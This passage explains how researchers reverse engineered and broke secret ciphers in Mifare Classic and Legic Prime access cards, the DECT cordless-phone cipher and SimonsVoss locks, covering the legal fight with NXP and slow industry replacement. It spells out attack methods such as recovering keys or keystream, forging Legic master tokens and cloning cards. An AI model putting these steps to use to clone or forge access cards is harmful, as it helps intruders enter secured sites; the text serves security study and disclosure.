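Garcia and colleagues then found an attack much faster than the one using rainbow tables. It needs one or two attempts by a reader to authenticate a fake card, less than a second of computing and about 8 megabytes of memory. The reader replies to the card with an encrypted number. Anyone can calculate the unencrypted number from the card's nonce, and comparing the two gives 32 bits of keystream. The attack works backwards from this keystream to the key.

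The attack is fast because the filter's inputs are regularly spaced. When the register shifts by two places, the bits in odd positions move to other odd positions. The first, third and fifth keystream bits therefore depend on one half of the register, and the second, fourth and sixth depend on the other half. An attacker can solve the halves separately. Similarly, a six-digit lock that could be opened three digits at a time would take at most 2,000 attempts instead of a million.

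For each half, the first keystream bit leaves 2¹⁹, or about 524,000, of the 2²⁰ possible combinations. Each further keystream bit adds one unknown register bit, which doubles the list, but also rules out about half of the entries, so the list stays about the same size. The attacker then sorts both lists to quickly find the pairs of entries that fit the feedback rule, instead of searching through 281 trillion keys.

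This gives the register's state during the exchange, and an attacker can work back from it to the key because linear feedback can be run backwards. In the toy register, 0011 must have come from a state that began 011, since those bits moved one place to the right. The new bit on the left is 0 and is the XOR of the old first and last bits, so the old last bit was also 0. The previous state was therefore 0110, which is the key. Crypto-1 also starts with the key in its register, so an attacker can recover it the same way, with a little extra work to remove the nonces.

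### NXP goes to court

The group cloned its first card on Friday 7 March 2008 and used it to open a secured door at the university. Government cryptographers came to check the result the next day, and NXP learned of it on Sunday. Garcia and Jacobs write that the country raised its alert level that weekend because ministries and military bases used the card for their doors. The university announced the flaw on 12 March but held back the details until a conference in October.

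At first, Fred Rausch, the head of NXP's Dutch branch, brought the researchers a large bottle of wine and offered to cooperate under a confidentiality agreement, which Jacobs refused to sign. The company wanted to delay publication until 2010. In June, Rausch wrote that the paper violated NXP's intellectual property rights and that the company would hold those responsible liable for the damage. NXP then sued both the university and Jacobs personally. Computable's *krakers ov chipkaart mogen publiceren* (2008) reports that the judge barred the researchers from speaking while the case was pending.

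The court in Arnhem rejected NXP's request on 18 July. EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip* (2008) summarises the reasoning. A publication ban would restrict freedom of expression under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, so NXP had to show convincingly that a pressing social need required it. The judge found that the university had acted with due care, and that informing the public about the chip's defects served an important interest and helped people take precautions. The court attributed any damage to NXP to "the production and sale of a chip that appears to have shortcomings", as quoted in TechRadar's *TFL responds to Oyster hack ruling*. NXP did not appeal. In 2013 an English court took a different view and, at Volkswagen's request, temporarily stopped researchers from publishing a car-key cipher.

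The Dutch ruling is convincing on who was to blame, but NXP's argument was mainly about timing. Rausch complained in DutchNews' *Researchers can publish NXP chip exposé* (2008) that the article would appear before NXP had time to take extra security measures, and said NXP had wanted to prevent large-scale cloning. Software makers can repair a flaw in weeks, but an operator with millions of cards may need years. Garcia and Jacobs concede that nobody could replace all the cards in six months, but argue that this was long enough to review a system and add other checks.

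A ban would also have covered only one of the two groups that knew the cipher. Nohl's team had already published the filter's structure, and a determined reader could have repeated the Radboud experiments. Jacobs's paper made the attack easier, but banning it would probably have gained NXP much less than the two years it wanted.

### Fares and doors after the ruling

The Dutch fare card, the OV-chipkaart, was already in political trouble. In January 2008, Roel Verdult, a Radboud student, had appeared on television walking repeatedly through the gates of the Rotterdam metro, using a Ghost to imitate the disposable ticket. That ticket was a Mifare Ultralight, which has no encryption, but people in the public debate often confused it with the Classic. The junior transport minister, Tineke Huizinga, survived a no-confidence motion.

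Two reviews disagreed about how urgent the problem was. The Dutch research institute TNO thought criminals could not profitably forge fares and advised replacing the cards within two years. Royal Holloway, a college of the University of London, considered fraud more likely in a national system and wanted replacement to start immediately.

Defenders of the Dutch card pointed out that London's Oyster card worked well with the same chip. In April 2008, three Radboud students went to London to test this argument. They recorded exchanges at a quiet station and recovered the keys to more than 20 sections of memory. They then restored the money they had spent on a trip and travelled again.

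Schneier (2008), in *Why Being Open about Security Makes Us All Safer in the Long Run*, wrote that people might ride for free but that there would be no disaster. He was right about fares. Garcia and Jacobs report that by early 2014 the Dutch system was detecting and blocking a few dozen manipulated cards a day, and that fraud was much lower than under the old paper tickets. A central computer can detect a card that holds more money than the passenger paid in. The daily figure counts only detected cards, though, and part of the drop in fraud came from the gates, which paper tickets did not need.

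Doors often have no such second check, and there are no comparable figures for intruders. Some of the most sensitive buildings added entry checks and later changed their cards, while others did neither. *Ciphertext-only Cryptanalysis on Hardened Mifare Classic Cards* (Meijer and Verdult, 2015) still listed ministries, banks, prisons and nuclear power stations among the card's users.

### Hardened cards and a hidden key

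The first Radboud attacks needed an exchange with a genuine reader, and some companies that installed the systems dismissed the attacks as impractical for that reason. In 2009, Garcia, van Rossum and colleagues showed in *Wirelessly Pickpocketing a Mifare Classic Card* that an attacker could get one key from the card alone in under half a minute and the rest within seconds. Courtois independently found a card-only attack and pointed out that the victim could be someone in the next seat on a train.

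These attacks relied on predictable nonces and on an error message that some cards send after a failed authentication. NXP corrected both in the Mifare Classic EV1, which generates properly random nonces and no longer sends the message. The Dutch fare system also moved to a newer Mifare Classic with a better random number generator but the same cipher.

Fixing a third flaw would have made the card incompatible with existing readers. Each byte the card sends has a check bit, which records whether the byte contains an odd or even number of ones. The card calculates this bit from the unencrypted byte and encrypts it with the same keystream bit as the first bit of the next byte. XORing the two encrypted bits cancels the keystream and reveals whether the original bits were equal. Meijer and Verdult built an attack on this small leak alone. It requires one known key and, according to Teuwen's *MIFARE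 Classic: exposing the static encrypted nonce variant* (2024), about 1,200 encrypted nonces.

Around 2020, Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics, a Chinese maker of unlicensed compatible chips, released the FM11RF08S. To block that attack, the card sends the same encrypted nonce every time for a given key and section of memory, so an attacker cannot collect 1,200 different ones. It withstood all published card-only attacks until Teuwen, of the French security firm Quarkslab, tried commands that the ordinary protocol does not use. One of them gave access with a hidden key, which Teuwen recovered and found to be identical on every FM11RF08S tested. Anyone who knows it can find all of a card's other keys. Finding them all took 17 minutes for a card with 32 different keys and about half an hour in the worst case.

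An older hidden key opened earlier Fudan cards, an Infineon card, and NXP's own chips from 1998 to 2001. Teuwen doesn't know who introduced it or why, and a factory test function could look the same from outside. Fudan may have copied an older chip so closely that it copied the hidden key too. The Berlin team's work could not have settled the matter because it left out the control logic, which handles the card's commands.

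The hidden key shares the main disadvantage of a secret algorithm. It is the same in every unit and the owner cannot change it, so one person's discovery affects all the cards. Many owners may not know they have these cards. Quarkslab's *mifare classic static encrypted nonce and backdoors* (2024) reports finding Fudan cards in numerous hotels in the United States, Europe and India.

The Mifare Classic is still widely used. *Mifare Classic cards security* (Klinowski, 2025) lists its uses as public transport, car parks, hotels and access control. ZMI's *RFID security 2026* says that many companies' door and time-tracking systems still rely on it or on similarly outdated cards, though ZMI sells such systems and benefits if customers upgrade.

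Newer cards with published ciphers have had problems too. In *MIFARE DESFire in Practice*, Přeučil, Oswald and Novotný found exploitable weaknesses in real installations of the DESFire, a later card in the same family that they describe as generally considered secure when configured properly. In May 2026, Teuwen, Nye and colleagues presented attacks on cards that use 3DES and AES in the talk *BREAKMEIFYOUCAN!*. The attacks reduce the number of keys an attacker has to try or relay the signal from a distant card. An operator can defend against many of these problems by changing settings or keys, whereas the owner of a Mifare Classic has to replace the card.

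### What the 14 years were worth

Secrecy did protect Crypto-1. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, built a machine that could search every 56-bit DES key. Crypto-1 has a 48-bit key, so it has 256 times fewer keys to search. If Philips had published the cipher in 1994, a moderately funded attacker could have broken it by brute force by 1998 at the latest. Instead, operators used a cheap card for another ten years, and for most of them the worst outcome was some free travel.

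However, this compares Crypto-1 in secret with Crypto-1 in public. Philips could also have used a better design of about the same size. Nohl and colleagues suggested several changes that would have needed no extra chip area:

| Flaw | Possible change |
|---|---|
| Short key | Generate nonces in the cipher's own register and use the 16 bits saved to extend the key to 64 bits |
| Nonces that repeat after power-up | Leave out the reset, which itself takes up hardware |
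| Linear mixing of key and ID | Add the filter's output to the register while the key or ID goes in |
| Linear feedback | Feed part of the filter's result back into the register during encryption as well |

With a 64-bit key, the array of 64 FPGAs would need about six years instead of 50 minutes, if the larger cipher ran equally fast. The company had already used the third change in Hitag2, which fed its filter's output back into the register during setup. Independent reviewers would very likely have noticed the repeating nonces too, since Plötz came across them in one short recording.

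These changes would not have made the card secure. Nohl and colleagues said it would still be unsuitable for high-security uses, and they doubted that such a small circuit could hold a strong cipher. The fast Radboud attack would also have remained a danger unless the designers had chosen less regular positions for the filter's inputs. But with public review in the 1990s, buyers of door systems could at least have learned that the card was secure enough for bus fares but not for doors.

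The 14 years of secrecy are also an upper limit. Teuwen found a Chinese patent application from 2001, linked to Fudan, that appears to describe Crypto-1. If it does, the cipher stayed secret from a competitor for only about seven years, and its design was in a public document for up to half the time Western customers thought it was hidden. Garcia and Jacobs suspect that intelligence agencies or criminals may also have known of the weaknesses. They have no direct evidence, but anyone exploiting such a flaw would have good reason not to reveal it.

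The number of cards affected is uncertain. Garcia and colleagues use a figure of 200 million for the Mifare Classic, which was about 85% of the contactless smartcard market. They attribute the usual figure of a billion to the whole Mifare family, which includes cards with other ciphers or none. The Classic's commercial success left Philips and later NXP with little reason to re-examine the design. Garcia and Jacobs believe that by March 2008 hardly anyone at NXP still knew how the card worked, and that the company's cryptographers had to look for the old manuals.

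## Legic Prime: an access card with no secret key

Legic Prime, a contactless card that the Swiss company Legic put on the market in 1992, had no secret key, whereas an attacker who knew the design of Crypto-1 still had to find one. Military sites, government departments, power plants, hospitals and airports across Europe used Legic Prime to control entry, and canteens and resorts used it to store money.

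Two members of the Mifare team, Plötz and Nohl, analysed this card next and presented the results in a talk, *Legic Prime* (2009), two years after the first Mifare talk, and in a 2011 paper, *Peeling Away Layers of an RFID Security System*. By their account, Legic deliberately made cards and readers hard to buy. The only documentation of the radio protocol covered just its lowest layers. It came from Legic's failed application to make the protocol an international standard, and it had stayed online. Legic's website advertised that customers needed "no sensitive passwords", because special cards called master tokens carried the authority to set up other cards and readers.

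### The whole chip in two weeks

The card's chip has only about 500 gates, compared with roughly 10,000 on the Mifare Classic. Plötz and Nohl used the same method as before, but reconstructed the entire digital circuit instead of tracing one corner of the chip. This took them two weeks. They already had the tools and the practice, so a newcomer would probably have needed longer.

Martin Schobert, a student at Humboldt University in Berlin, developed the tools from the Mifare project into a program called Degate between 2008 and 2011. In *Softwaregestütztes Reverse-Engineering von Logik-Gattern in integrierten Schaltkreisen* (2011), he described it as the first free software to cover the main steps of the work. Degate finds gates, helps to trace wires, and exports the netlist in Verilog, a language for describing circuits, so that the user can simulate the chip.

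Schobert thought outsiders mainly lacked software. People could learn the methods in a few weeks, and many research institutes already had the equipment, which cost about €1,000 to €10,000. Commercial programs were too expensive for university groups and small security firms. Degate, a free program, did not fully solve this problem. Its current project page describes the original version as unstable and mostly inactive from 2013 to 2018, before a new maintainer took over.

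### A keystream without a key

Fewer than 100 of the gates generate the keystream. They form two shift registers, A with seven bits and B with eight, which work much like the toy register. A's new bit, for example, is the XOR of its first and last bits. At each step, three bits of A make a number from 0 to 7, and this number selects the bit of B that becomes the next keystream bit. Schobert simulated the recovered netlist and got this sequence for one starting state:

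| Step | Register A | Register B | Number from A | Keystream bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0010101 | 10101010 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1001010 | 01010101 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1100101 | 00101010 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 0110010 | 10010101 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0011001 | 11001010 | 3 | 0 |

The number comes from A's fifth, fourth and third bits, in that order. In step 3 they are 1, 0 and 0, which is 4 in binary. The bit at position 4 of B, counting from 0, is 1, so the keystream bit is 1.

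The 7-bit register A returns to its starting state after 2⁷ − 1 = 127 steps, and the 8-bit register B after 2⁸ − 1 = 255. Since 127 and 255 have no common factor, the pair repeats after 127 × 255 = 32,385 steps. The card generates a bit about every 99.1 microseconds, so it gets through the whole sequence in 3.2 seconds. Plötz and Nohl wrote that the stream repeats after 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 bits, but that is the maximum for a single 15-bit register.

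Those 32,385 steps include every combination of nonzero states, so every session with every card uses part of the same sequence, which fits into about four kilobytes.

At the start of a session, the reader chooses a seven-bit number and sends it to the card unencrypted. The first bit is always 1, which leaves 64 possible numbers. Both sides load this number, and nothing else, into their registers. In experiments, a keystream recorded with one card and reader also worked with any other, which confirmed that there was no key.

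For this reason, Plötz and Nohl called the function obfuscation rather than encryption. Legic's generator hid messages only from people who didn't know the algorithm, whereas encryption also hides them from people who know the algorithm but not the key. An eavesdropper who knows the design can read the starting number from the radio signal and compute the rest. Owners also had no key they could change after the disclosure.

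### Fourteen hours with a card

The card itself can be used to find the keystream, so imaging was not strictly necessary. The first bit of a reader's command is 1 for reading and 0 for writing, and it reaches the card XORed with the current keystream bit. Write commands are longer than read commands, so the card ignores a command of read length if its first bit decrypts to 0. An experimenter can therefore send a command of that length with an unencrypted 1 as its first bit. If the card answers, the keystream bit was 0; otherwise it was 1. The experimenter then switches the card off, starts again with the same number and tests the next position.

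Each trial has to run from the start of the sequence to the bit in question, so the average wait is 1.6 seconds, half of 3.2. Repeating this for 32,385 bits takes a little over 14 hours, which agrees with Plötz and Nohl's estimate of about 14 hours. In their slides, they called this a "complete break, even without a microscope". Someone with the recorded sequence could imitate a card or a reader without learning which circuit produces it.

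The design had stayed out of public view for 17 years, but that is poor evidence that it was hard to discover. Once someone understood the command format, an unattended device could have recovered the keystream in less than a day. More likely, few people tried, partly because the hardware was so hard to obtain, and Legic's control over sales may have protected the card more than its circuit did.

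### Commands and checksums

The chip images revealed the generator, but many of the system's rules were in the reader and its software. To find them, Plötz and Nohl made a genuine reader request card IDs repeatedly while they recorded the radio traffic. They XORed the replies of two cards that had received the same starting number, which cancelled out the keystream and left the difference between the two IDs. This showed that each reply carried one byte of the ID and four more bits, which they took to be a checksum.

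Checksums of this kind are designed to catch accidental errors. They are linear, so flipping a particular data bit always requires the same change to the checksum, whatever the rest of the message contains. Plötz and Nohl flipped one bit of a recorded reply and tried the 16 possible changes to the checksum until the reader accepted one. Repeating this for all eight data bits takes at most 128 attempts and gives a table of eight corrections.

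The corrections combine by XOR. If flipping the first data bit needs the correction 0110 and flipping the second needs 0011, flipping both needs 0110 XOR 0011, or 0101. The keystream doesn't interfere, because flipping a scrambled bit also flips the original bit. The researchers used much the same method to recover a second checksum, which covers the whole ID, and then worked out the formulas from the tables.

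The card did not reply if the researchers changed the first bit of a request, but it always replied if they changed any of the others. They concluded that the reader got the ID by reading the first five bytes of the card's memory, not by sending a special command. It could read all the remaining bytes the same way, including sections marked as read-protected and most of the data that users had deleted.

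Software in official readers enforced the rules about who could read or write a section. The card itself enforced only two restrictions on its memory: nobody could change the ID, and one two-byte field could only count down. Even a strong cipher between card and reader would therefore not have protected a section from anyone with a reader that ignored the rules.

### Forging authority

Legic organised authority as a hierarchy, with Legic or a licence partner at the top, followed by system integrators, customers and the customers' sites. Each member of the hierarchy has an identifier, called a stamp, and creates stamps for the level below by adding at least one byte to its own. In an invented example from Plötz and Nohl, a customer has the stamp 5B AD C0 and its Berlin site has 5B AD C0 DE. A reader accepts a section of a card if the section's stamp begins with a stamp the reader is authorised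 for. The holder of a master token that may create others can issue tokens with longer stamps that begin with the master token's stamp.

The Berlin site is not supposed to issue cards for the customer's Bonn site. But its stamp contains the customer's stamp, which anyone can get by removing the last byte. No secret distinguishes a genuine master token from an invented one. Official readers would not write tokens without authority, but a custom reader could.

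Plötz and Nohl created a master token with an empty stamp. An empty stamp is a prefix of every other stamp, so this token could authorise an official reader to read and write sections belonging to any installation. Legic's software rejected certain other tokens with very short stamps, which suggests that someone had recognised part of the danger.

Legic Prime is the purest case of protection by secrecy alone because every layer depended on outsiders not knowing how it worked. The stored data was masked with a checksum of the card's ID, which was also on the card. Legic Prime had no secret key, whereas secrecy in the Mifare Classic concealed a weak cipher with a short key. Plötz and Nohl thought another access card, HID Prox, was even less secure, but it did not scramble its data at all.

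They did not think that delegation itself was the problem. In their 2011 paper, they proposed calculating each stamp with a cryptographic hash function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse:

child's stamp = Hash(parent's stamp, data identifying the child)

This structure is a hash tree, an idea that dates back to at least 1988. The customer can calculate the stamps of both its sites, and so can a reader that holds the customer's stamp. The Berlin site cannot calculate the customer's stamp from its own, so it cannot calculate Bonn's either. Plötz and Nohl also wanted devices to use the stamps as secret keys for a published cipher such as AES, instead of sending them unencrypted.

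The stamps would have to be much longer than before, because a three-byte parent stamp has only about 16.8 million possible values, and a site could hash each one until the result matched its own stamp. With a hash tree, Legic could still create cards for every customer, and so could anyone who stole the top stamp. But a thief would need a particular secret number, whereas forging a Legic Prime token required only knowledge of the format.

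Plötz and Nohl suspected that master tokens for Legic Advant, the successor card, could also be copied, although they had not analysed Advant. Because a reader retains a token's authority after the owner has put the token back in a safe, they inferred that the token must give the reader everything needed to make a copy, without any strong check that the reader is genuine. The inference is plausible but not certain, because Legic could have built a shared key into its readers for that check.

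### Legic's response

Plötz and Nohl released software for reading the cards but held back the card emulation and the full protocol. They warned that others could easily work these out, and six months later their updated *Legic Prime* (2010) noted that somebody had.

In January 2010 a German television programme reported that five airports used Legic Prime cards. DW's *Airport Security* (2010) named them as Hamburg, Berlin-Tegel, Stuttgart, Dresden and Hanover, and reported that hackers had entered a restricted area at Hamburg. But SecureIDNews' *Deciphering the German airport hack* (2010) cited new reports that journalists had only discussed how someone might get in. European rules required airports to check more than a badge.

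Legic's chief executive, Klaus Klosa, told SecureIDNews that the card's fixed method reflected the technology of 1992. "Such methods are based on keeping the algorithms which are used secret," he said, whereas current methods used open algorithms and secret keys. This was close to stating Kerckhoffs's principle. The card's age only partly excuses its design. A chip with 500 gates had no room for DES, but by 1994 Philips was selling cards with a cipher as small as Crypto-1. A similar cipher would have made Legic's chip considerably larger, but it would have given owners a secret key they could change.

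Legic advised customers to add PINs, video monitoring or biometric checks, and said many airports were already moving to Advant, which it had introduced in the early 2000s. Hamburg airport had 15,000 cards to replace. Advant supports AES, but Legic also kept the old method for compatibility. In a brochure, LEGIC (2011) still offered "LEGIC encryption" for uses such as parking, alongside DES, 3DES and AES for other applications on the same card.

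The migration away from Legic Prime is still incomplete. In *Unprotected NFC card manipulation leading to free top-up* (October 2025), Robertz and Hager reported that some German canteens still accepted the cards for payment. The balance was stored only on the card, so cardholders could raise it. They recommended checking balances against a central database, the kind of check that limited fraud with Dutch fare cards. The payment company replied that its customers were responsible for issuing secure cards. CERT-Bund, the German government's computer emergency team, declined to coordinate the disclosure because the cards were already known to be insecure.

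## Cordless phones and door locks: imaging combined with other methods

The second cipher that the Mifare team traced on a chip was the Digital Enhanced Cordless Telecommunications (DECT) Standard Cipher, or DSC, which encrypts calls on cordless phones. Around 2009, manufacturers were shipping 90 million DECT handsets a year, and alarm systems, door controls and wireless card terminals used the same standard. Nohl, Tews and Weinmann published the complete design in *Cryptanalysis of the DECT Standard Cipher* (2010). They obtained it from chip images, a patent and experiments with a working phone chip.

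Eavesdroppers could listen to many cordless phones without knowing the cipher. In *Attacks on the DECT authentication mechanisms*, Lucks, Schuler and colleagues (2009) described a cheap way to impersonate a base station and listen to every call a handset made. Many phones did not require encryption, so an attacker could switch it off. After some manufacturers fixed this, their customers' privacy depended on the cipher itself.

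### From a patent to a complete design

The team found no program that contained DSC, so they started from a 1994 US patent by the French company Alcatel. It gave the lengths of the cipher's shift registers and described the uneven way they move. The patent alone was not enough to decrypt a call, because it left out the feedback positions, the rules that decide how far each register moves, the function that produces the keystream and how the key is loaded.

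The researchers filled the gaps using a phone chip from National Semiconductor. The cipher is a circuit on the chip, not part of the phone's firmware, but instructions available to the firmware gave the researchers almost complete control of it. They could load any contents into the cipher's registers and read them back. They could also make the registers step evenly, as they do while the key is loaded, or unevenly, as they do during encryption.

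Stepping the registers evenly revealed their feedback positions. In DSC's registers, the bit that drops off the end is XORed into several positions at once, whereas the toy register computes one new bit from several old ones. Suppose an experimenter loads the first register with a 1 in the last place and zeros everywhere else. After one step, ones appear in the feedback positions, 5 and 16 (counting from 0 at the last place).

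For uneven stepping, the team loaded states with few ones, changed single bits and observed which changes made a register move a different distance.

The function that produces the keystream took the most work because the instructions do not expose its output. The team made one device send frames full of zeros and had another "decrypt" them, starting from register contents the team chose. Decryption XORs each frame with the keystream, so the zeros came out as the keystream. As the Radboud group had done with Crypto-1, the team flipped single register bits to find out which ones affected the output, and worked out the formula by interpolation.

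The toy filter, d XOR (b AND c), shows how interpolation works. If all the inputs are 0, the output is 0, so the formula has no constant term. Setting only d to 1 gives 1, so d is a term. Setting only b or only c to 1 gives 0, so neither is a term by itself. Setting both b and c to 1 gives 1, so b AND c must be a term. DSC's function has seven inputs and so only 128 input combinations, compared with about a million for Crypto-1's filter.

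| Part of the design | How the team learned it |
|---|---|
| Register lengths, uneven stepping, one bit of memory, number of initial rounds | Patent |
| Feedback positions | Stepping the registers evenly |
| Bits that decide how far each register moves | Stepping unevenly after changing single bits |
| Function that produces the keystream | "Decrypting" frames of zeros; also chip images |
| Order in which the key and frame number go in | Trying the possible orders |

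Meanwhile, Starbug read the cipher from photographs of the chip, using the techniques from the Mifare Classic. Nohl and colleagues describe this work in one sentence and don't mention any disagreement between the two results, so it is hard to tell how much the images contributed. They were certainly useful as a check, because a mistake in tracing wires and a mistake in interpreting an experiment would hardly produce the same 14-term formula.

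The patent also disclosed that after 11 of the initial rounds, the cipher checks for a register full of zeros and puts a 1 in it, because the register would otherwise stay at zero. With random keys, a register should be full of zeros at that point in about one in 100,000 frames, so someone who had left out the rule could have tested their version against a real phone for a long time without noticing.

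### Four registers and 40 rounds

DSC's registers hold 80 bits in total. One more bit stores the previous keystream bit, which brings the internal state to 81 bits.

| Register | Length in bits | Feedback positions | Steps per keystream bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 17 | 5, 16 | 2 or 3 |
| R2 | 19 | 2, 3, 12, 18 | 2 or 3 |
| R3 | 21 | 1, 20 | 2 or 3 |
| R4 | 23 | 8, 22 | 3 |

R4 does not contribute directly to the keystream. It helps to decide how far the others move. Each of the first three registers takes two steps, plus a third if the XOR of three particular bits is 1. One of these comes from R4 and the other two from near the middle of the other two registers. For R1, the rule is

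steps = 2 + (R4 bit 0 XOR R2 bit 9 XOR R3 bit 10).

If those bits are 1, 0 and 1, their XOR is 0 and R1 takes two steps. If the bit in R2 changes to 1, R1 takes three. The output function then combines the two lowest bits of R1, R2 and R3 with the stored bit.

Before each frame, the phone feeds a 64-bit key and a 35-bit frame number, padded with zeros to 64 bits, into all four registers. It then runs the cipher for 40 rounds and discards the output. These rounds are supposed to mix the key so thoroughly that the first keystream bits reveal nothing useful about it.

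By most measures, DSC looks stronger than A5/1, the mobile-phone cipher that the same organisation had standardised five years earlier. Its state has 81 bits instead of 64, its output depends on seven bits instead of three, and its output function is nonlinear. But A5/1 runs for 100 rounds before producing keystream, more than DSC does.

### Guessing how far the registers have moved

DSC's registers are hard to analyse because they step unevenly. If an attacker knew exactly how many steps a register had taken, they could write each of its bits as an XOR of certain key bits and frame number bits. After only 40 rounds, the number of steps is still fairly easy to guess.

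Each register takes two or three steps per round, with roughly equal probability. By the second keystream bit, after 41 rounds, it has taken between 82 and 123 steps. The most likely totals are 102 and 103. A guess of 103 for all three registers is right about once in 545 frames.

When the guess is right, the attacker can calculate the frame number's contribution to the six register bits that enter the output function, and remove it. The remainder depends only on the key, so it is the same in every frame. For each recorded frame, the attacker checks which of the 64 possible values of these six bits would produce the observed keystream, and gives each of those a vote. Most votes are noise, because the guess is usually wrong. Over enough frames, the correct value still collects slightly more votes than the others, and it gives the attacker six equations for the key.

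This basic version needs about 262,000 keystreams and still leaves 2⁵⁸ keys to try. To improve it, Nohl and colleagues considered 35 possible step counts for each register, which gives 42,875 combinations, and used more of the keystream. They ranked the resulting equations by reliability and kept the best 30, which left about 17 billion (2³⁴) keys. In 100 simulations with 32,768 keystreams each, the attack found the key 48 times. The success rate was 1% with half as many keystreams and 95% with one and a half times as many. Processing the data took about 20 minutes on a 16-core computer, and a graphics card could try the remaining keys in two minutes.

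To obtain keystream, an eavesdropper has to know or guess what the phone is sending. Some base stations update the call timer on the handset's display once a second, and one phone split each update into five frames. Collecting 32,768 keystreams takes almost two hours at five a second, or 11 minutes at 50 a second, the highest rate the control channel allows.

The paper calls the small number of rounds DSC's one major design flaw. With more rounds, the likely step counts spread over a wider range and any single guess is right less often. The first 40 keystream bits of each frame are reserved for control messages, so the cipher has run for 80 rounds before it encrypts any speech. The attack on speech needed about 75,000 keystreams to succeed half the time, a little over twice as many as before. So even 100 initial rounds would probably have only slowed the attack. The number of rounds was the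 easiest flaw to fix, but the attack also depends on registers that are linear once the step count is known, and on phones that send predictable data.

Silence is predictable too, because the phone's speech encoder turns perfect silence into a string of ones. In *Improved Cryptanalysis of the DECT Standard Cipher* (2015), Coisel and Sanchez of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre developed a version of the attack that needs about a quarter of the data. They tested it on phones from several brands, and it worked even though real silence matched the expected string of ones only 85 to 90% of the time. Their 2017 journal article of the same name puts the speech required at under 2.8 minutes, compared with more than 11 for the earlier attack.

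### A slow replacement

ETSI, which maintains the DECT standard, added two algorithms based on AES, DSAA2 for authentication and DSC2 for encryption. Both date from 2011, according to the March 2022 edition of the standard, *Digital Enhanced Cordless Telecommunications (DECT)*, which still allows manufacturers to include the old cipher, DSC. An earlier edition, *Digital Enhanced Cordless Telecommunications (DECT); Common Interface (CI); Part 7* (2017), prints the new algorithms in full but omits DSC as "confidential", more than seven years after Nohl and his co-authors had published it with a working program.

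According to ETSI's *Digital Enhanced Cordless Telecommunications (DECT); DECT security technical review* (2017), the replacement DSAA2 runs in software at no extra cost, so there is no reason to leave it out of a new product. The other replacement, DSC2, needs new hardware or more processing power. The review calls DSC weak and estimates that it can be broken in minutes to hours, but accepts it for cheap voice phones that regularly change the key during a call (re-keying).

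That was a defensible compromise. The German phone maker Gigaset says in its *FAQ* that a key may stay in use for at most 60 seconds. A phone receives 100 frames of speech a second, so an eavesdropper gets at most 6,000 keystreams under one key, even if the whole minute is silent. With 8,192 keystreams, the attack by Coisel and Sanchez found the key in 3% of simulations when it left about two billion keys to search. It succeeded more often when it left more keys, but the search then took far longer. Re-keying therefore protects most calls against the published attacks, though a better attack could change this. ETSI also expected its own assessment to change as computers became faster.

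The industry adopted the new algorithms slowly. *DECT Today* (2015), the magazine of the industry's association, the DECT Forum, reported that six companies had certified 33 products under the Forum's security programme by October 2015. The programme then covered re-keying and other improvements to the old system, but not DSAA2. Certification for both AES-based algorithms began only in November 2022, as the DECT Forum's *DECT Security Step B&C Certification Available* (2022) announced, and since January 2023 new applicants have had to support both. Gigaset offers DSAA2 as a software update for its business phones but has not decided when to introduce DSC2, according to its undated FAQ.

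These programmes give little information about home phones. DECT Forum's *Certification* page recommends security certification particularly for healthcare, banking and government, and the Forum's separate programme for home phones covers compatibility and call quality. ETSI was willing to accept the old cipher in cheap home phones, so many of them probably still use it.

### Ciphers in firmware

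Many products implement the cipher in firmware, unlike the DECT chip, whose firmware only controlled it. Driessen (2013), in *Practical Cryptanalysis of Real-World Systems*, describes two secret satellite phone ciphers that researchers in Bochum, Germany, recovered from firmware. Recovering one of them required a new disassembler for the phone's processor, and the cipher took up a small fraction of about 300,000 lines of disassembled code.

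After the researchers published the other satellite cipher, journalists in Syria, Afghanistan and Iraq contacted Driessen. They had chosen satellite phones because they thought the local governments could not listen in.

The Bochum group next studied the SimonsVoss electronic lock on Driessen's own office door. SimonsVoss, a German company, led the European market for electronic locks. By April 2012 it had installed a million locking cylinders and sold more than three million transponders, the battery-powered devices that open them. Its customers included prisons, embassies, banks, airports and the German armed forces. In *Fuming Acid and Cryptanalysis*, Strobel, Driessen and colleagues (2013) analysed the then-current version, the 3060 G2. They first listened to the radio traffic, but a lock and a transponder exchange 11 messages each time, and the researchers concluded that they could not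 work out the calculations behind those messages without looking inside the devices.

### A custom chip without a cipher

Both the lock and the transponder contain a custom SimonsVoss chip, a standard microcontroller and a separate memory chip. The custom chip was an obvious place to look for a secret cipher because no documentation for it was available. The team opened several of these chips and photographed them through an optical microscope.

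Strobel and colleagues found a gate array, a chip with a fixed grid of transistors that the customer's wiring turns into a circuit. Its features were 2 micrometres in size, large enough to see easily. It had 2,320 transistors available for logic, which they considered too few for a cryptographic algorithm.

The transistor count alone doesn't quite prove that. A two-input NAND gate takes four transistors, so the chip had room for at most 580 gate equivalents, which is far too few for AES but enough for a cipher as small as Crypto-1. The team found stronger evidence by tracing most of the chip's digital circuits, which mainly woke the microcontroller periodically and converted data to and from radio signals.

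The images showed that the custom chip did not contain the cipher, so only the microcontroller could run it. Without the images, someone who had found an algorithm in the firmware could not have ruled out that the custom chip carried out another part of the calculation. The result also meant that copying the contents of the two memories was enough to clone a transponder, because the custom chip held no unique identity.

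The team defeated the microcontroller's read protection and disassembled the program. They then added code that made a real lock or transponder output its memory contents during a successful authentication. This let them check their interpretation of the program against the device's actual behavior, much as the DECT team could compare its photographs with its experiments.

### Getting around DES

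Each transponder has its own 128-bit key, which the locks calculate instead of storing. Every lock in an installation holds the same four system keys and uses one of them, with the transponder's ID and some other data, to calculate that transponder's key. The lock then sends a challenge, and both devices calculate a 64-bit response. The transponder sends the first half, and the lock replies with the second half if the first is correct.

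The calculations use a slightly modified version of DES and a function that SimonsVoss invented. The researchers considered the modified DES strong apart from its short key. They named SimonsVoss's function "the obscurity function". It scrambles 16 bytes over eight rounds, mostly by adding bytes together and dropping any carry beyond the eighth bit.

Addition is a poor way to hide a key because carries move in only one direction. The last digit of 4,738 + 2,951 depends only on the 8 and the 1, so someone trying to recover the original numbers from such sums can solve for the last digits first and then work left. The same is true of binary numbers. The obscurity function occasionally shifts a value to the right, which mixes some higher bits into lower ones, but too rarely to prevent the attack.

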